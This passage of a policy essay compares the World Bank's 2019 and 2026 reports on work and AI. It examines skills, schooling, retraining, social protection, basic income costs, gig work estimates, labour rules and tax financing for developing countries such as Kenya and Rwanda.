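A government like Kenya's or Bangladesh's can do little about where companies develop AI or how fast rich countries adopt it. The 2019 report's advice is about what people learn and what support they get when they lose their income, both of which such a government can change.

### Three kinds of skill

The advice on learning rests on the claim that human capital protects workers from automation. In its 2019 overview, the World Bank named three kinds of skill that were gaining value: advanced cognitive skills such as complex problem-solving, sociobehavioral skills such as teamwork, and combinations of skills that make people adaptable, such as reasoning combined with self-efficacy (belief in one's ability to handle new situations).

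The report's main evidence was the growing share of jobs that rely heavily on advanced cognitive and sociobehavioral skills. Pay for these skills was rising too. In Ethiopia the share of high-skill occupations grew by 13 percentage points, and in Bolivia by 8 points between 2000 and 2014. But these figures come from a period when machines mostly did routine tasks, and the report's three kinds of skill, the third being adaptability, have fared differently since.

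Advanced cognitive skills have lost the most protection from automation, since AI now does much of the analytical work that graduates do. Whether these skills still give workers an advantage depends on how people and AI work together, and two trials had opposite results. In the trial that gave call-center agents an AI assistant, newer and less skilled agents gained most and the most experienced gained little. Otis and colleagues (2024) gave small-business owners in Kenya access to an AI adviser, in an experiment the World Bank cites in its 2026 report. Owners who were already doing well gained, and those who were struggling did worse.

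The results probably differed because the two groups had different problems to solve. Callers to a help desk ask many of the same questions, so an AI assistant can give a beginner a good answer. A shopkeeper who asks how to raise sales gets a list of plausible ideas and has to judge which ones suit the shop. Two British trials loosely fit this explanation. According to the World Bank, technical staff in the public sector saved 56 minutes a day with AI coding assistants, while civil servants in general saved 26 minutes with an office assistant. The Bank attributes this to technical teams knowing when to distrust the output. But the tools and the work also differed, and time saved does not measure how much work people did.

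These results don't cover pay or job security. If a beginner with AI can handle as many calls as a veteran, the employer has less reason to pay extra for the experience that used to protect the veteran. AI has also improved a lot since the Kenyan trial, so struggling owners might get better advice today.

Sociobehavioral skills still protect workers in face-to-face jobs. They have offered less protection in customer service, one of the occupations where young Americans' job prospects have worsened, because AI can often calm an angry customer by text or telephone. Workers who calm frightened patients while changing their dressings are still safe from automation, partly because the work is physical.

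Adaptability has the best support. The World Bank finds that AI has most harmed the employment of people who have few transferable skills and are less able to adapt. It bases this on three studies of online freelancers, who can switch tasks more easily than a payroll clerk can, so the finding may not apply to ordinary employment. The idea is also slightly circular, because it is easy to call people adaptable after they have found new work. Saying beforehand what a school should teach to make them adaptable is much harder.

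### Schooling, degrees and retraining

The overview calls investment in human capital "a no-regrets policy", meaning that it pays off whatever the future holds. This is convincing for basic schooling and early childhood. Children learn fastest before the age of five, and in many countries a year at school yields only a fraction of a year's learning. People need to read and count under almost any forecast, even if they get most of their advice from chatbots.

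The 2019 report introduced a Human Capital Index, which estimates how productive a child born in 2018 will be as an adult, compared with a child who has full health and a complete education. In the countries that invest least, the answer was between a third and a half. The World Bank estimated that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the index would add 1.4 percent to annual growth for 50 years. Compounded, that is

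1.014^50 ≈ 2.0

so the economy would end up about twice as large as it would otherwise have been. The estimate assumes that skills will keep raising output as they did in the past, which AI could change. Even if the true gain were half as large, teaching children to read would still be worth the money.

A university degree, by contrast, may not protect workers from automation, because its value depends on which work is left for people. It was not reliable protection in 2018 either. University graduates made up almost 30 percent of the unemployed in the Middle East and North Africa, according to the same overview. A government that moves money from primary schools to universities to build human capital is taking a risk it could well regret.

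People also learn at work. The World Bank estimated that each extra year of work raises wages by 3 percent in cognitive occupations and 2 percent in manual ones. Over ten years, that compounds to about 34 percent and 22 percent. The fall in entry-level hiring therefore deprives young people of both a first salary and the training that would have made them valuable later. Schools may not be able to supply that training.

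The 2019 team had little faith in retraining adults. They wrote in the overview that "only rarely do adult learning programs get it right" and called for better design and evaluation. Yet the World Bank now relies heavily on retraining. In the safety net discussion of its 2026 report, it proposes packages that combine short-term income support with fast training and help finding a job. Programs of this general type reach about 5 percent of the population on average and cost 0.25 percent of GDP.

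One of its examples is a tax officer who retrains for audit analysis after AI takes over the officer's data entry. In the next chapter, the Bank describes revenue authorities that already use AI to find compliance risks that manual audits missed. The officer may still be useful, since somebody has to question the taxpayer and judge the evidence. But the new job is also exposed to AI, and one round of retraining may not be enough.

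### A minimum that does not depend on a job

In most countries, social insurance follows a model that Otto von Bismarck created in nineteenth-century Germany. Employers and employees pay a tax on wages, and employees get a pension or other benefits in return. VoxEU's column on the 2019 report points out that the model needs steady wages, a clear employer and a fixed retirement age.

The 2019 World Development Report proposed a guaranteed minimum of support for people without formal jobs, such as a motorcycle-taxi driver in Kampala. General taxes would fund it, and people would receive it whether or not they work. They could also get insurance that does not require a formal job, part of it compulsory and part voluntary. Coverage would expand step by step, starting with the poorest.

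This proposal depends very little on any view of automation. Most workers in emerging economies were informal before generative AI existed, and they would need protection even if AI never displaced anybody. The numbers in the two reports make the point. In 2018 the World Bank counted 2 billion people in informal work. In 2026 the World Bank puts the workers in low- and middle-income countries who are highly exposed to AI but poorly placed to use it at about 43 million, roughly a fiftieth as many. (The Bank also describes this group as about 10 percent of employment in those countries, which can't be a share of all workers there.)

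AI adds a reason to provide social protection that doesn't depend on having a job, because some people who are covered now could lose their coverage. A bank clerk in Accra may have a pension and health insurance through work, and would lose both if AI eliminated the job.

Social protection coverage has expanded, but much of the jump in the published figures must come from counting different things. Kim wrote in his 2018 foreword that four out of five people in developing countries had never known social protection. The World Bank now reports that 4.7 billion people in low- and middle-income countries are covered and 1.6 billion are not, so about three-quarters have some coverage. (It calls them all "workers", but the world has only about 3.5 billion workers.) The 2019 overview's version of Kim's figure refers only to social assistance, while the new count includes any kind of social protection.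 Another 400 million people get benefits too small to keep them out of poverty, and in low-income countries three out of four people get nothing if they lose their job.

### What a basic income would cost

A universal basic income, a regular payment to every adult regardless of income or work, is the simplest form of a guaranteed minimum. The 2019 team called it untested and too expensive for emerging economies. According to VoxEU, a payment equal to the average poverty gap, roughly the amount by which poor people fall short of the poverty line, would cost 9.6 percent of GDP in low-income countries and 3.5 percent in upper-middle-income ones.

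The payment would be tiny. Take an invented country with a GDP of $800 per person, where half the people are adults. Spending 9.6 percent of GDP gives each adult

0.096 × $800 / 0.5 ≈ $154 a year

or about 42 cents a day. That matters to someone who is very poor but would not replace a clerk's salary.

Low-income countries spend 1.6 percent of GDP on social protection, according to the World Bank, so the basic income would cost six times what they spend now. Upper-middle-income countries spend 6.4 percent, and a basic income at this level would cost them a little over half of their current spending. It is therefore fair to call the basic income too expensive for Malawi, but debatable whether it is too expensive for Brazil.

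Richer countries would not find a basic income easy to fund either, because they would have to match more generous benefits. A basic income at the level of existing cash transfers would cost 13.8 percent of GDP in Finland, 10.1 percent in France, 8.9 percent in Britain and 3.3 percent in Italy, and abolishing the old allowances would not always cover that cost. The best argument for making the benefit universal is that nobody has to apply. People in the European Union claim only about 60 percent of the social benefits available to them, because of stigma, paperwork or not knowing about them.

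The case for smaller, targeted payments is stronger. The VoxEU column called the evidence that cash transfers improve health and education "irrefutable". Since then, Bossuroy and colleagues (2022) have studied a program in Niger that the World Bank reports improved consumption, income and well-being. The program served very poor households and tackled psychological obstacles as well as a lack of capital. Its results are good evidence for helping the poor, but they reveal little about how office workers would live on a basic income if AI took their jobs.

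### How many people do gig work

Djankov told Khosla that gig work was "trivial" for the job market as a whole. The 2019 report's best estimate was that less than 0.5 percent of the world's active labor force did gig work, which is fewer than 17.5 million people. *Working Without Borders*, a 2023 World Bank study by Datta, Chen and colleagues, put online gig work alone at 4.4 to 12.5 percent of the global labor force, or 154 to 435 million people. Chen had been on the 2019 report's core team.

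The definitions differ in two ways that affect the estimates in opposite directions. The 2019 overview defined the gig economy as organizations hiring independent workers for short-term engagements, which can include driving and delivery. A World Bank blog post on the newer study defines online gig jobs as tasks that people perform fully online, such as translation or data labeling. This narrower range of work should, on its own, give a lower number.

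But the newer study counts far more people as gig workers. The lower figure, 154 million, comes from web traffic and platform data and covers everyone registered on a platform. The upper figure comes from an experimental online survey in 17 countries and includes people who do gig work on the side or only occasionally. The survey estimate falls to 132.5 million, or 3.8 percent of the labor force, if it includes only people whose main job is gig work. Datta and colleagues also searched for local platforms that earlier studies had missed, and found that the pandemic had brought rapid growth.

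Even 3.8 percent is more than seven times the 2019 figure, so the team probably underestimated gig work, at least in developing countries. That doesn't weaken its advice, because a larger gig economy makes insurance that doesn't depend on an employer more useful. About half of the gig workers in the newer survey had no pension plan, and in Nigeria three-quarters had none. Datta and colleagues recommend covering all informal and self-employed workers rather than building a separate scheme for gig workers. That seems sensible, particularly now that online freelancers are losing work to AI and some will have to find other informal jobs.

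### What the Bank proposes now

In its 2026 report, the World Bank keeps the principle of separating social protection from jobs but is more cautious about a guaranteed minimum. Kim had called for a universal minimum, while the Bank now writes that the change "may involve moving toward" one "in some cases". It puts more weight on individual accounts that workers carry from job to job.

Its main example is EjoHeza, a voluntary savings scheme in Rwanda that people can join by mobile phone. There is no minimum contribution, and the state pays the running costs. A taxi driver who takes a job in a shop keeps the same account. But EjoHeza is for long-term saving, so it does little for a driver who loses work next month, and people who earn little can't save much. Chile's unemployment insurance deals with this better by adding a shared fund to the individual accounts.

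The 2019 report proposed expanding social protection to the poorest first. The 2026 report would start where expansion is easiest for governments, with formal employees, large firms and major platforms, and then turn to the workers most exposed to AI. This is practical and would reach many of the office workers whom AI threatens first, but farm laborers would wait longer.

The World Bank also suggests that benefits should start automatically when warning signs appear, such as a jump in unemployment claims within an occupation. A trigger based on claims could work when a call center closes, but it would miss informal workers, who have no insurance to claim, and graduates who never get hired. The Bank also lists falling employment in a sector and, elsewhere, online vacancies as possible signals. Vacancies look more promising because the damage so far has shown up in hiring.

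The most important change may be a less visible one, which is that the Bank now wants subsidies for displaced workers to have end dates, so that temporary help "does not become a permanent substitute for work". That is reasonable if the workers find other jobs. But on the same pages the Bank expects 1.2 billion young people in emerging markets to reach working age within a decade, and only about 420 million new jobs. The permanent minimum proposed in 2019 was in this respect better suited to an uncertain future, because it would help people whether or not new work replaced the old.

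Technology has at least made social protection easier to deliver. Djankov told Khosla that electronic payments had made a minimum income possible in countries where it had been impossible a few years earlier. In April 2020 Togo launched Novissi, a fully digital cash program for informal workers hit by the pandemic, and could do so quickly because mobile money was already widespread. But under digital systems in several African countries, remote communities have lost benefits because they had no network coverage, because registration was in English, or because nobody corrected an algorithm's errors.

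### The dispute over labor rules

The most contested advice was to loosen labor regulation. World Development Report 2019 argued that rules on dismissal and severance pay make employers carry risks that the state could carry better. Once everybody had a guaranteed minimum and insurance, governments could relax some of these rules and let people move between jobs more easily.

In *The World Bank's flagship report this year is on the future of work*, Duncan Green (2018) reviewed a draft from early April 2018 for the charity Oxfam. He read it as opposing minimum wages, favoring easier dismissal and preferring state benefits to severance pay. His deeper objections were that the plan assumed a capable and well-meaning state, which many poor countries lack, and that it ignored the power of employers, who can push wages down when they can dismiss people freely.

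The International Trade Union Confederation also objected to both the draft and the final text. *Vast role for governments*, an article in the magazine *Development and Cooperation*, reports that the unions found the final report too market-orthodox because it broadly favored allowing whatever employers and employees agree on. The article disagrees and calls the report "quite statist", given its demands for universal social protection and better taxation. Both descriptions are accurate, since a state can tax and spend heavily and still leave workers to bargain individually with employers.

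The published overview is more guarded than the draft Green described. The World Bank wrote that governments could rebalance labor regulation "where appropriate" as people became better protected. It also called creating formal jobs the best policy, in line with the ILO's decent work agenda. That answers part of the criticism, but workers could still easily lose the old protection long before they get the new one. A parliament can repeal a dismissal law quickly, whereas EjoHeza took five years to reach 3 million savers.

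The evidence since 2022 partly supports each side. Firms have adjusted to AI largely by hiring fewer beginners. Dismissal rules don't protect people who were never hired, and strict ones may make firms more reluctant to hire them. But the research linking AI to a smaller share of income for European workers found that the effect came mainly through lower wages, which unions and minimum wages exist to prevent. The 2026 report recommends that employers do more than critics of its predecessor might expect, including giving early notice when they plan to automate tasks, but it treats much of this as voluntary.

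### Who would pay

The 2019 team put the cost of its package (human capital, basic social protection and opportunities for young people) at 6 to 8 percent of GDP. Its overview suggested several sources of money:

| Source | Where | Possible revenue, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient tax systems | Sub-Saharan Africa | 3 to 5 |
| Fewer exemptions and a uniform rate in value added tax | Costa Rica and Uruguay | more than 3 |
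| Property taxes | Middle-income countries | 3 |
| Property taxes | Poor countries | 1 |
| Carbon pricing | China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia | more than 6 |

A poor African country that achieved the first reform and also taxed property would raise 4 to 6 percent of GDP, and even 6 percent would only just reach the bottom of the range.

Djankov hoped that global companies could fill the gap. He told Khosla that the very rich hide profits and gains from tax worth 6 to 8 percent of global GDP, enough for health and education if countries shared it equally. The World Bank's overview puts the loss from corporate tax avoidance far lower, at $100 billion to $240 billion a year, or about 0.1 to 0.3 percent of world GDP at the time. The two estimates may not measure quite the same thing, but the overview also gives 6 to 8 percent as the cost of the whole package, and perhaps that cost got mixed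 up with the tax figure in conversation.

The 2026 report points instead to subsidies for fossil fuels, farming and fisheries, which the World Bank puts at 8 percent of global GDP. Estimates that high usually include the unpaid cost of pollution, which is not money that governments could spend on pensions.

Most of the taxes in the table fall on things that stay in the country, such as land, fuel and shopping, so governments can collect them wherever AI companies book their profits. But they will collect less if AI shrinks the local income people use to pay these taxes. Suppose a Kenyan bank replaces staff who earned $1.5 million a year with a foreign AI service that costs $1 million. At a hypothetical income tax rate of 20 percent, the government loses $300,000. It recovers $150,000 from a 30 percent tax on the bank's extra $500,000 in profit. That leaves it $150,000 short, while the former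 staff need support and spend less in local shops.

One remedy is a withholding tax, which the local buyer deducts from its payment to the foreign supplier and hands to the government. The World Bank (2018) noted at the report's launch that such taxes were becoming more relevant as digital firms grew. A 10 percent tax on the local bank's payment would yield $100,000 and close two-thirds of the gap, unless the supplier raised its price to offset it. Djankov expected no global treaty on taxing platforms soon, because the companies had too much political power. He recommended a closer look at countries such as South Korea and Brazil that had begun to legislate on their own. A small country has less leverage than either, because its business matters less to an AI company.
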